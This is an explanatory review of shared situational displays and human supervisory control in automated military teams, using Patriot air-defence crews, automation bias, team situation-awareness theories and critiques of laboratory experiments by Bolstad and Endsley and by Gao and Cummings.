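# Shared situational displays and human oversight of highly automated military teams

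## What a shared situational display is and what automation changes

A shared situational display is a screen, or a matched set of screens, that shows several crew members the same picture of a situation. The picture includes positions on a map and, in an automated military system, conclusions that software has drawn, such as that a contact is an aircraft or is hostile. The people using the display often belong to a highly automated team, in which machines do most of the detecting, classifying, planning or steering while people supervise, decide or intervene.

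Air defence adopted automation early. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) first describes gun crews who found targets by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. From the mid-1950s, long-range bombers and expensive missiles made that impractical, so commanders tried to have the best-placed unit fire one or two missiles at each attacker. Computers took over much of the work of choosing that unit. The American Missile Minder system pooled data electronically and recommended which unit should engage each threat. Patriot, the missile system the U.S. Army fielded in the 1980s, moved part of that logic into the weapon itself.

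### One radar contact, three people

A Patriot battery is a convenient example because its crew is small. U.S. Air Forces Central, the American air command for the Middle East, describes three people in a truck-mounted shelter: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. Together they judge whether they may engage a track, the computer's running record of one moving object. The arrangement is old but still in use. *Pfc. Diaz explains the Patriot Fire Control Enhancement Operator/Maintainer Role* (Shirley-Jones, 2025) is a video of a soldier describing his work as a tactical control assistant.

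Suppose an aircraft enters the battery's radar search area. The radar detects and tracks it, and sends the track data to the weapons-control computer in the shelter. The officer and the assistant see a symbol appear on their consoles and begin to move, but nobody in the shelter handles the raw echo. The communications specialist, who works at the radios and the voice station, may learn of the contact only when somebody mentions it.

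Next, the symbol gets a label. Software classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and the track carries one of three identities, which the U.S. Army field-manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* lists as unknown, friendly or hostile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crew's job is to apply outside information and context. For example, the officer may know that a friendly flight is due back along that route, or the specialist may have just heard battalion headquarters ask about the same track.

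A good deal of this travels by voice, even where the Army has automated the exchange of data. The manual generally reserves three circuits between battalion and brigade for the air battle. One carries the automatic data link. The tactical directors at the two headquarters use the second to discuss identification, and their assistants use the third to discuss engagement.

The decision to fire comes next. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until a person authorises the engagement. The officer authorises it and an enlisted operator launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019). In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, and that person has roughly 15 seconds to do so, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The crew may also need permission from outside the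 shelter. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot, although a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for anyone to ask.

After launch, the computer steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's seeker helps guide it the rest of the way. The crew can still abort the missile in flight. From first echo to interception, the three crew members rely only on symbols, labels and what other people tell them.

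### Whose screen does everyone see?

"Sharing a display" covers at least three different arrangements, and evidence about one of them does not transfer automatically to the others.

Under full-screen sharing, each person can see everything on a colleague's display. Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, used this arrangement in a two-player laboratory game. An air commander watched a radar screen and chose which incoming aircraft to destroy, while an intelligence officer identified the aircraft from the readings of three sensors. The monitors were about six inches apart, so the commander could see the sensor readings used for each identification, and the officer could see the radar picture that each request was based on.

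In the extract-sharing version of the same game, a barrier separated the two players. The officer received only the commander's list of requests in order of priority, and the commander received only the finished classification, shown as a change of colour on the radar screen and a points value. Somebody has to decide in advance what information an extract will include. In the Patriot shelter, the extract might be a single line on the officer's console showing that the voice link to battalion has failed, without the specialist's other equipment readings.

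The military calls one agreed, continuously updated picture of forces and events that several people or headquarters use a common operational picture. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describe it as a continuous display of common data that helps several commands monitor a mission together. The picture need not match anyone's working screen. In the example crew's case, the shelter, the battalion and the brigade would all see the same track with the same identity.

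Each of these arrangements can fail in a different way. A full view of a colleague's screen takes time to read, which operators may not have during an engagement. An extract leaves out any information its designer did not foresee would be needed. With a common operational picture, a wrong identity reaches every headquarters at once, and because every screen shows the same error, comparing them by telephone would not reveal it.

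### Awareness in one head and in three

A display is meant to produce situation awareness. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, who co-authored the two-player experiment, and has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The officer reaches the first level by noticing a fast symbol descending towards the battery, and the second by recognising that its path and speed fit a friendly jet on its way home. The third level is foreseeing that the jet will turn away within a minute, or that the automatic mode will fire before it does. A display can supply almost everything the officer needs for the first level, but the other two also require training and knowledge that may not be on any screen.

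Cummings and colleagues note disagreement over how well such awareness predicts performance. They add that interrupting people with test questions may disturb the task being studied, and that people's ratings of their own awareness reflect their judgement more than what they know.

Bolstad and Endsley distinguish team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member of a crew has the awareness that his or her own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of what more than one of them needs to know. They draw each person's requirements as a circle, and shared awareness concerns only the area where the circles overlap.

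In the example of the failed voice link, the communications specialist must know about the failure in order to repair it, and the officer must know because an order to hold fire might not get through. The state of the link is therefore part of the overlap between what the two need to know, while only the specialist needs the details of the repair. If the specialist knows about the failure and the officer does not, both shared awareness and team awareness have failed on that point, because the officer lacks information the job requires. Neither has failed if the officer and the assistant do not know how to repair a radio, since their jobs do not require it.

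The definitions also give different results when people agree on something false. If three people all mistake a friendly jet for a missile, they understand it the same way, so their shared awareness is high on a literal reading of the term, but their team awareness is poor. A display that brings everyone into agreement can raise shared awareness without improving team awareness, and any study that measures only agreement will miss this.

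### What the supervisor no longer sees

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated systems, watching them work and stepping in, instead of steering them by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while thinking about spacecraft. Signal delays prevented controllers on the ground from steering in real time, so some of the control had to move on board. The operator commands a computer, the computer runs the process, and the operator learns about the process only through the computer. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues point out that the concept dates from the 1960s but that research has still largely neglected it for air and missile defence.

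Sheridan's scale of automation has ten steps, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode matches the fifth step, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode matches the sixth, at which the operator has a limited time to object before the computer acts. With this one-step change, a distracted crew's failure to respond no longer prevents the system from firing at whatever the computer has selected.

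Automation hides several things from the crew, beginning with the raw data. It filters and combines readings from different sources before anyone sees them, a process Cummings and colleagues call data fusion. Some fusion is unavoidable, since no crew could read every radar return. But the display can then show a symbol where there is no object. Patriot batteries operating close together, for example, have produced false targets on operators' screens. Showing more detail doesn't easily solve this. In preliminary work on software for matching missiles to missions, military users found a detailed display too laborious and a graphical summary too sparse for them to understand the problem fully.

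People tend to overlook uncertainty when data are missing from a display. Bolstad and Endsley told intelligence officers that one sensor was right 75 per cent of the time and the other two 50 per cent. For a third of the aircraft all the sensors agreed, for a third some readings were missing, and for the rest the readings conflicted. When the best sensor contradicted the other two, officers identified fewer than 60 per cent of the aircraft correctly. Accuracy hardly suffered when readings were missing, and the officers behaved as though the absent sensor would have agreed with the ones they could see. But if two sensors read "F-16" and the third reading is missing, the third might have been "F-18", and the officers would not see the conflict.

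Bolstad and Endsley also concluded that blanks did not reduce the officers' confidence, because officers spent no longer looking at those cases. Viewing times are weak evidence of confidence, since they did not rise for conflicting readings either, perhaps because the game was so fast. The accuracy results are more reliable, though they come from 16 pairs of paid volunteers. They raise a concern for shared displays, because an air commander who receives only the word "F-16" cannot tell whether three sensors agreed or one was outvoted, and has no reason to ask.

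Automation makes it harder to notice when a colleague is struggling, and this loss is the hardest to measure. When an operator works out an identity by hand, others can see or hear some of the effort, such as a second look at a reading, a long pause or a muttered question, and this can prompt somebody to help. A machine shows only a finished classification, which looks the same whether the case was easy or nearly a coin toss. People who watch the computer also have less to do from moment to moment, so a colleague who has lost track of the situation looks much like one who is following closely. Bolstad and Endsley include non-verbal communication and a shared environment among the ways a team comes to share awareness, and crews spread over several sites usually have neither.

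### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of advice, instead of checking other information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose work Hawley and colleagues cite, found that people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to sources that contradict them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes people who favour a system's output despite contrary information. A crew shows the bias when it follows a recommendation without examining it, even if the recommendation is correct and a crew that had checked it would have fired at the same target.

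The U.S. Army met the problem after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, who then commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, worried that operators were not taking in what their displays showed them and had an "absolute trust in automation", as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, record. They set against it the idea of positive human control, meaning that a decision to shoot or to hold fire rests on conscious judgement and not on uncritical acceptance of what the system recommends. (States and lawyers now argue over a broader demand, meaningful human control.)

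Carelessness explains only part of this. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and laboratory work on vigilance suggests that even motivated people struggle to stay attentive to a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Operators can also trust the automation too little. Hawley argues that those who refuse to give it enough latitude may be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

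Having several people check a track is a safeguard only if at least one of them consults something other than its label. When the officer, the assistant and the battalion all read "hostile" from the same fused track, their agreement is not independent evidence that the label is correct.

### What is left to say?

If everyone sees the same picture and the machine does most of the work, the people around it may have little reason to talk. Speech takes time, and 15 seconds is not much. A question about something already on the screen takes two people's attention away from it. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on human teams that gives this view some support, since high-performing teams ask fewer questions and still get the information they need. It also reports that teams generally do better when their members offer information unasked. A display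 might do all of this sharing for them, or it might supply only the easy part, the positions and labels, and leave people to supply intentions, doubts and news from outside the system.

Army practice leans towards the latter. Madison and colleagues list the common operational picture alongside briefings in which subordinate commanders restate the mission in their own words, so that a superior can check that they understand it. They also warn that people may end up merely supervising AI outputs without the understanding needed to intervene. The Army's use of these briefings shows that it considers such talk useful, but doesn't establish that it works.

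Talk can also do harm. Hawley recounts that before one of the 2003 shootdowns, commanders had put launchers on standby so that batteries in automatic mode could not fire without a second look. A false missile track appeared, and the tactical director at battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed a Navy F-18. A subordinate might have prevented this by asking, "Do you want us to engage?" A plain indication of each battery's mode on the director's own screen might also have prevented it.

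## Why seeing the same picture does not guarantee a shared understanding

The order that led to the loss of the F-18 concerned a track that the computer had supplied, but the misunderstanding was about what would happen when a launcher became ready. This fits a point repeated in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024), that people can be aware that they share a situation without understanding it in the same way. Of two officers looking at the same track, one may take it for an attacker and the other for a stray, and their actions may then conflict.

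It is also hard to tell whether people share an understanding. CNA, a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, acknowledges that there is no generally accepted, objective way to measure shared awareness.

### A display is one device among several

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, proposed a model with four components, which Bolstad and Endsley (1999), in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, summarise:

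- **Requirements** are what members need to share, and the question is whether they know it. They include each person's assessments and forecasts, which colleagues usually cannot get in any other way.
- **Devices** are the means of sharing, such as speech, gestures and shared displays.
- **Mechanisms** are chiefly shared mental models, meaning a common understanding of each other's tasks, goals and likely actions. These help two people read the same symbol in the same way.
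- **Processes** are working habits, such as questioning assumptions, checking for conflicting information and planning for contingencies.

The crew in the Patriot shelter could mishandle the failed voice link at any of these points. The specialist may not realise that the officer needs to know about it. The officer's console may have no indicator for it. The officer may see an indicator but think it means the line is quiet. Or the officer may understand that the link has failed, but the crew may never have agreed what to do when an order to hold fire cannot get through. A better screen would add the missing indicator and might prevent the misreading, but it would do little about the other two problems.

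In this model, speech and displays are both devices, so a display can replace some talk. A good display should reduce talk about positions and labels but leave talk about how people interpret them. Bolstad and Endsley found less talk with an extract display in a later version of their game. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, object that the model mostly breaks down the end result and includes little on how a team builds and maintains its awareness.

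### Knowing that the others know

Common ground is what people know and know that the others know, which lets them rely on it when they act together. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of adding to it grounding. A speaker presents something and the listener gives evidence of having understood, until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. An order to fire should therefore need firmer evidence than a remark about the weather.

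Until the speaker has evidence of understanding, the listener could be in any of the four states Clark and Brennan describe: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing only that someone did, hearing the words correctly, or understanding them. The same states apply to radar symbols. When a track turns hostile, the officer's screen looks the same whether the assistant missed the change, saw only a flicker, read the label, or understood that the system will fire in 15 seconds.

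Clark and Brennan's work suggests that an officer needs more than a lack of objections to judge whether others have understood. They argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence, such as a nod or a "yeah", a reply that makes sense, or a colleague's unbroken attention, because otherwise they would accept a good deal with little justification. When details must be exactly right, people repeat the words. Callers to British directory enquiries read the number back more than 70 per cent of the time, and an operator reads back a track number for the same reason.

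People also try to minimize the combined effort of speaker and listener, and the medium affects which ways of communicating take little effort. Inside the shelter, the officer can point at a symbol and see the assistant turn to look, but the tactical director at battalion can do neither. On a radio channel that carries one voice at a time, speakers have to say "over" to give someone else a turn. Unlike speech, a symbol on a display remains available for people to check again.

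So a common display should shorten talk, because people can say "this one" instead of describing an object, but they should still need acknowledgements, especially between separate sites. These need not be spoken, since a button that marks a track as seen would supply some of the same evidence. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle et al., 2004) applies the theory to linked computer screens, where a designer has to choose how much detail to transmit and how often to refresh it.

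*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* says that every party to a joint activity is responsible for maintaining and repairing common ground, and finds that research on software agents still falls short of what this requires. For example, a classifier that displays the label "hostile" on a screen will not ordinarily detect that the officer looks puzzled.

It is unclear how well grounding theory applies to military teams. Carletta (2002), in *Seeing eye to eye*, points out that researchers have mostly studied grounding in the laboratory, in face-to-face conversations between two people. A battery talking to a battalion over several circuits is in a very different situation.

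### Interaction as the team's thinking

Interactive team cognition, a theory associated with the psychologist Nancy Cooke, locates a team's thinking in the interaction between its members, whereas Endsley and Jones's model can make team awareness look like the sum of what each member knows. According to *Team Cognition as Interaction*, researchers have to measure a team's thinking at the level of the team. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, add that interaction shapes what members think and do in ways that nobody could predict from the members alone.

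In one experiment, people who could already tie their own shoes as fast as they ever would had to tie one in pairs, with each person using one hand and holding one lace. The pairs needed about 20 attempts to get near their solo times. Everyone already knew how to tie the knot, but they had to learn to do it together. The more closely their hands moved in step, the longer they took. In a related experiment, two people wagged their fingers at their own comfortable speeds while goggles blocked their view. Once they could see each other, they drifted into a common rhythm that neither had chosen.

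The experiments suggest that being able to see each other can lead people to do the same thing when the job needs them to do different things, though a task with shoelaces is very different from the work of a missile crew.

On this theory, a crew of well-informed people with an excellent display might still perform badly if they had never worked together, and testing each person's knowledge would not reveal the problem. Stopping them from talking would also remove part of the team's thinking, even if every fact were on the screen. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of teams that include AI, similarly argues that adding a capable AI teammate does not automatically improve results.

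Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, sensibly treats an exchange as evidence of team cognition only if it concerns the task, somebody takes it up, and it changes the team's understanding, plan or coordination. Counting messages alone would make the theory too easy to confirm, because any talk would then count as team cognition.

### Different pictures that fit together

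Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues developed the theory of distributed situation awareness, which drops the requirement that team members see things alike. As Gao and colleagues explain it, people with different tasks need different information, so their views have to be compatible but not identical. Each person only has to be able to interpret what the others pass on. Equipment can also hold some of the awareness.

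In the shelter, the specialist may know that headquarters is asking about a track, while the officer knows that a friendly flight is due. Neither needs to know everything the other knows, but headquarters' question has to reach the officer, who can see why it matters. According to *Technology as Teammate*, researchers in this tradition therefore concentrate on such exchanges. In *Distributed Situation Awareness*, a thesis on command and control, Sorensen recommends analysing the team's tasks before an operation, its communications during it and its critical decisions afterwards.

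Stanton and Salmon's view is closer to Endsley's than it first appears, since her overlapping circles also leave much of what each person needs to know outside the overlap. They disagree about the overlap itself. Endsley wants the officer and the specialist to understand the state of the voice link in the same way. Stanton and Salmon accept that one may see it as a repair job and the other as a missing safeguard, provided that the right message passes between them. On their view, identical screens would add little and might distract.

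Under the theory, equipment can hold awareness, so the whole system might count as aware of a friendly jet because a database contained the jet's flight plan, even if no person had read it. Assessing human oversight therefore requires a separate test of what the people knew.

### The case for keeping quiet

None of this shows that crews should talk more. Teams coordinate explicitly by asking and telling, and implicitly by acting on what members can see or expect of one another. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, and later Jean MacMillan and colleagues, are associated with the view that good teams rely less on explicit coordination as their workload rises.

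A crew can have good reason to talk little. If a question and its answer take five seconds, two people lose a third of a 15-second window, perhaps while a second track is turning hostile. A crew that planned properly already knows who will check the flight schedule and who will watch the firing mode, and the display shows each of them when to act. The crew may be silent only because it discussed these tasks the day before. This would also explain why high-performing teams ask fewer questions in the research that Lyons and colleagues reviewed.

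*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) cites one estimate that communication errors lay behind 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents over two decades, and another that poor communication made up about 40 per cent of the situational factors in naval groundings. These figures leave out the flights and voyages that ended safely, where communication may have been just as poor. They also don't show that more talk would have helped, because an ambiguous order is a communication error too.

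Implicit coordination depends on accurate expectations. The tactical director in 2003 expected "ready" to mean "prepare", and silence could not have shown him that he was wrong. A crew may also be quiet because everyone knows what to do or because everyone is overwhelmed. Bolstad and Endsley found that the pairs they studied talked less as the workload rose, which fits either explanation.

Rosen et al. note in *Tightly Coupling Cognition* that most research on teams has dealt with coordinating actions and has neglected complex planning and problem solving. Deciding whether a machine's label is wrong may be closer to problem solving. If so, results from teams that do well without talking may not apply.

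### Where the predictions part

The theories predict the same results for many crews, so the useful cases are those where their predictions differ. The table gives predictions derived from each theory.

| Theory | Effect of a good common display on talk | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four components | Less talk about positions and labels, while assessments and forecasts still need discussion | Under load, full copies of colleagues' screens help as much as extracts chosen for shared needs |
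| Common ground | Shorter descriptions, but acknowledgements remain | Crews do equally well when nobody can tell whether a colleague has noticed a change |
| Interactive team cognition | Exchanges about the task stay necessary, especially when something unexpected happens | Well-informed strangers do as well as a practised crew |
| Distributed situation awareness | Little effect, since talk occurs where one person's work depends on another's | Identical pictures work better than different, compatible ones |
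| Implicit coordination | Talk falls under load at no cost | Silence makes practised crews less accurate even in familiar situations |

One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Practised crews with a good common display would face a familiar attack without being allowed to speak. Implicit coordination predicts that they would perform as well as usual, and perhaps faster, while interactive team cognition predicts that they would do worse. A second run would give everyone a button that marks a track as seen. The button should restore much of the lost performance if people had been unable to tell what their colleagues had noticed, but very little if the crew had needed to work out together what the track meant.

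No theory here predicts that a larger number of words improves performance. A study that only counts messages therefore can't decide between them.

### Two operators and one false label

A small calculation shows what a second person adds. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose that the machine labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and that each of two operators has a probability p = 0.4 of missing the mistake. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If their errors are correlated, the probability is

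p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation. It is 0 when one operator's error reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always go wrong together. The second term is the extra chance of a joint error that comes from the correlation. For every 100 false labels, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss it | Only one misses it | Neither misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 48 | 36 |
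| 0.5 | 28 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

At ρ = 1, the second operator catches nothing that the first would have let through.

A common display can raise ρ even if the operators never influence each other, because the same false labels can fool them both. Suppose that half of the false labels look convincing on the screen, so that each operator misses them 70 per cent of the time, and the other half look odd, so that each misses them only 10 per cent of the time. Each operator still misses 40 per cent on average, but both now miss the same label in 25 cases out of 100, instead of the 16 expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. Similarly, if the software hides a conflict between sensors, neither operator sees it.

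Talk between operators has its most direct effect on the cases that only one of them misses. If their errors are independent, one person doubts the label and the other accepts it in 48 cases out of 100. The doubt has no effect if the doubter says nothing, cannot stop the shot and is not the one who authorises it. An officer who decides alone misses 40 in 100, however correlated the two operators' errors are. The figure of 16 in 100 for cases that both miss assumes that either person's doubt is enough to prevent the mistake.

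Once both operators have accepted a wrong label, reading it aloud does not help them catch the error. Someone has to add information the display lacks or question the label. Suppose the specialist mentions a friendly flight due on that route, which halves each operator's chance of missing the error from 0.4 to 0.2. If ρ stays at 0.5, the chance that both miss it falls from 28 in 100 to 12 in 100. Hearing the same news might make their errors more correlated, but even at ρ = 1 the chance would be 20 in 100, so sharing the information would still help.

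Talk can also make matters worse. If the officer announces "that's hostile" before the assistant has looked, the assistant may go along with it, which raises ρ. Josten suggests that something similar happened aboard the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, which collided with the tanker Sola TS in 2018. The bridge team may have settled on a wrong idea of the situation and kept confirming it as they talked, though this is Josten's assumption about the crew's thinking.

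Independent doubts also have a drawback when the label is correct. Suppose each of two operators wrongly questions one correct hostile label in ten. If their errors are independent, at least one of them objects in 19 cases out of 100, compared with 10 if they always err together. If any objection stops the shot, independent errors would let more real missiles through, unless the crew could settle the doubt in the seconds available.

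## Experiments on displays shared between human operators

A laboratory game makes it easy to change what two people see of each other's work while leaving the work the same, which is hard to do in a working missile battery. In 1998 Bolstad and Endsley used their air-defence game, in which an air commander chooses which aircraft to shoot at and an intelligence officer identifies them. Each pair earned reward points for destroying enemy aircraft and lost some for destroying friendly ones. They also received penalty points, mostly for enemy aircraft that reached the base.

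### A view of the partner's screen

Sixteen pairs played ten rounds of ten minutes, five with a full view of the partner's screen and five with a barrier blocking it. Half of the pairs had the view first. In half of the pairs, partners read both their own and each other's instructions beforehand to learn the other's job, while the rest read only their own.

Pairs who knew each other's jobs collected about 150 penalty points a round, compared with 218 for the others. Seeing the partner's screen had mixed effects. Pairs who began with a barrier blocking the view did worst, collecting 244 penalty points a round while it was in place. But officers took longer to classify aircraft when they could see the commander's screen, probably because they spent time looking at it. They were fastest when they had seen the screen for the first five rounds and then lost the view.

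Bolstad and Endsley attribute this carry-over to the officer having learned what the commander needed by seeing the commander's radar, and keeping that knowledge without the distraction of the radar once the barrier went up. Seeing the radar early also seemed to make up for not having read the commander's instructions. If their explanation is right, a crew could get much of the benefit of a shared display by using it in training and switching it off in action.

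The design allows other explanations. After five rounds, the pairs who had started with the view lost it, and the pairs who had started behind the barrier gained it. In the last five rounds, the two groups therefore differed both in what they had learned and in what was competing for their attention. A group that stayed behind the barrier for all ten rounds would have helped to separate these effects, but the experiment had none.

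Bolstad and Endsley's two summaries of the result seem to conflict. They write in the 1998 abstract that shared displays improved team performance, but in 1999, when introducing their next experiment, they write that teams "actually performed worse with a shared display". They were most likely referring to different measures, since the abstract fits the penalty points and the later summary fits the slower classifications. Reward points did not differ significantly.

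Pairs who swapped instructions knew each other's jobs, but they may also have done better partly because they talked. They worked out a joint strategy and could discuss it between practice rounds and again during the break. In the other pairs, each person asked questions about the task while the partner was out of the room, and the experimenters allowed no discussion. The difference of 68 penalty points could come from reading the partner's instructions, planning together or both.

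Five of the six highest-scoring pairs settled on a method that needed few requests, in which the officer identified every aircraft as soon as it appeared and largely ignored the commander's list. Where the partners knew each other's jobs, the commander asked only about urgent cases, such as two aircraft about to collide. This looks like successful implicit coordination, although it overworked the officer and bored the commander. The screen never held more than six aircraft, and Bolstad and Endsley expected the method to fail with more.

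Bolstad and Endsley's significance tests are weaker than they look. The effect of job knowledge comes from comparing eight pairs with eight other pairs, so the test should account for how much pairs differ regardless of job knowledge. Bolstad and Endsley instead compared the effect with how much it varied from round to round, so a few unusually good pairs in one group could make it look significant.

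### Full copies and extracts

For the 1999 experiment, Bolstad and Endsley made the game harder. The reliability of each sensor now changed as the aircraft carrying it moved, and only the commander's map showed where those aircraft were. The officer therefore needed something from the commander's screen to judge the readings. Eighteen pairs took part, six in each of three arrangements:

- **No shared display.** A barrier separated the partners, as in 1998, so the officer had to learn the sensors' reliability by voice.
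- **Full shared display.** The partners could see each other's screens, and the officer could work out the reliabilities from the map.
- **Abstracted shared display.** Each screen had a small panel of items chosen from the partner's. The officer saw the reliabilities as percentages and a list of aircraft in order of distance from the base. The commander saw the sensor readings behind each label.

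Every pair could talk freely. They played nine six-minute rounds, with at most three, six or nine aircraft on the screen at once.

Full sharing gave the worst scores, with the fewest reward points and the most penalty points. The arrangements performed almost equally with three aircraft, but with full sharing, reward points stopped rising between six and nine aircraft even though more were available. This fits the four-component model, in which a display should show only what members need to share.

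The abstracted display led to better reward and penalty scores than full sharing. Compared with no shared display, it produced about the same reward points and slightly fewer penalty points, but the difference in penalties was not statistically significant. Bolstad and Endsley also report fewer penalties with the abstracted display at the two higher workloads, but they give no separate test against the barrier condition. Their conclusion that shared displays can "greatly" enhance team performance goes beyond these results. The scores fit the more modest claim that the abstracted display avoided the harm that came with full sharing.

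Under full sharing, over 50 per cent of the aircraft that officers classified were ones the commander had requested, compared with under 20 per cent in the other two arrangements. Bolstad and Endsley interpret the higher figure as a sign of better coordination, even though those pairs scored worst. They attribute the low figure for pairs without a shared display to a lack of teamwork, and the equally low figure for pairs with the abstracted display to partners no longer needing to ask. Both explanations are possible, but a low percentage is consistent with either. The best pairs of 1998 had also largely ignored requests, so following requests is a poor measure of how well a team works.

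#### Eighteen pairs or 162 rounds?

Bolstad and Endsley's 1999 analysis treats all 162 rounds as if a different pair had played each one. An F value compares the differences between conditions with the background variation, and its degrees of freedom show roughly how much independent information was used to estimate each. For reward points, the reported value is F(2, 153) = 8.68, where 153 is the 162 rounds minus the nine combinations of display and workload. But each pair used only one display, so a comparison between displays has 18 independent results, one per pair, and should have 15 degrees of freedom for error.

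The correction depends on how alike the rounds of one pair are. If c is the correlation between two rounds by the same pair, each pair's nine rounds inflate F by roughly 1 + 8c, so

corrected F ≈ reported F ÷ (1 + 8c)

With 2 and 15 degrees of freedom, F must exceed about 3.68 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The reward result would not be significant if c were above about 0.17, and the penalty result, with a reported F of 5.945, would not be significant if c were above about 0.08. Officers in this experiment differed consistently in accuracy and viewing time, so c is unlikely to be close to zero. Full sharing may still have harmed performance, but six pairs per arrangement are too few to be confident that it did.

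The two experiments agree less than Bolstad and Endsley suggest. They write that the poor scores under full sharing confirm their earlier findings. Officers were slower with a view of the partner's screen in both experiments, but in 1998 the pairs who began with that view had fewer penalty points than those who began without it. The harder game or chance differences between small groups of pairs may explain the reversal.

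### Two vehicles for one contact

Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied a task closer to supervisory control in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*. Three operators each supervised three simulated vehicles, which drove themselves to wherever the operator sent them. When unknown contacts appeared on a map, a scout vehicle had to identify each one before another vehicle could drop aid to a friendly contact or neutralise a threat. The operators communicated by typed chat and could hold down a button to see where their colleagues' vehicles were.

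In the first experiment, ten teams worked in two ways. In functional teams, each operator controlled all the vehicles of one type and did one kind of job. In divisional teams, each operator controlled one vehicle of every type, so anyone could handle any contact. Divisional teams coped better when contacts arrived in bursts, but their members more often sent vehicles to the same place, with about 17 such assignment conflicts per session compared with 10 in functional teams.

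In one case, Alpha and Bravo both claimed contact 1, so Charlie gave it to Bravo, who was closer, and sent Alpha to contact 2. In another case, Charlie sent vehicles to four contacts that colleagues had already claimed. Charlie's three vehicles ended up idle while nobody was assigned to contact 5.

Gao and Cummings (2014), in *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork*, explain both failures with a table of beliefs. Let k(i, j) be what operator i believes about the distance from a contact to operator j's nearest suitable vehicle, counted as infinite if j has none free. Operator i takes the contact if

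k(i, i) < k(i, j) for every other operator j

Operators go when they believe their own vehicle is the nearest one available. Suppose Charlie is busy, Alpha has a free vehicle 6 km away and Bravo has one 4 km away (the distances are made up). If everyone knows this, only Bravo goes. If Alpha wrongly thinks Bravo is busy, both go. If Bravo wrongly thinks Alpha has a vehicle 3 km away, neither goes.

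When an operator reports a move, colleagues can correct their beliefs about that operator, while an operator who asks what everyone is doing can correct their own beliefs about all the others. A display could replace both messages, but the operators would still have to agree on the rule that the nearest vehicle should go. Gao and Cummings offered the model as an explanation and had not yet tested it against performance.

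In teams that chatted more, contacts waited less time for a vehicle (r = −0.427). Shorter waits correlated with faster completion (r = 0.392), but the amount of chat did not correlate significantly with completion time. Gao and colleagues infer that communication helped indirectly. Multiplying the two correlations gives an indirect association of about −0.17, which would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in completion time. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since operators with less to do have more time to type.

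#### A misprinted result

The chapter also reports that functional teams were faster overall, with F(1, 24) = 1.484 and p < 0.01. Those two figures cannot both be right, because an F of 1.484 with those degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The decimal point may be misplaced, since an F of 14.84 would fit. For the interaction between team structure and the pattern of arrivals, F(1, 24) = 10.47 should give p ≈ 0.004, but the chapter gives 0.04.

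Both results come from an earlier paper by Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*. Their simulation reproduced the teams' performance, but they wanted more data before relying on its predictions. Gao and Cummings repeat the comparison without F values, so we can't tell from their paper which number is wrong. The overall advantage of functional teams is therefore best treated as unresolved until someone checks it against the original analysis. The error does not affect the chat correlations or the later experiment on displays.

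### Marking what a colleague has taken

In the second experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the divisional structure and tried to remove its main weakness. They tested two display tools on 24 new teams of three students. One tool turned a contact white and shrank it as soon as somebody assigned a vehicle to it. The other listed the contacts that nobody had taken yet. Each team worked with neither tool, with each tool alone and with both, in varying order.

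| Average per session | Neither tool | White icons | List | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 13.75 | 5.79 | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Time to complete a contact (seconds) | 292 | 277 | 262 | 242 |
| Vehicle travel time (seconds) | 47.8 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
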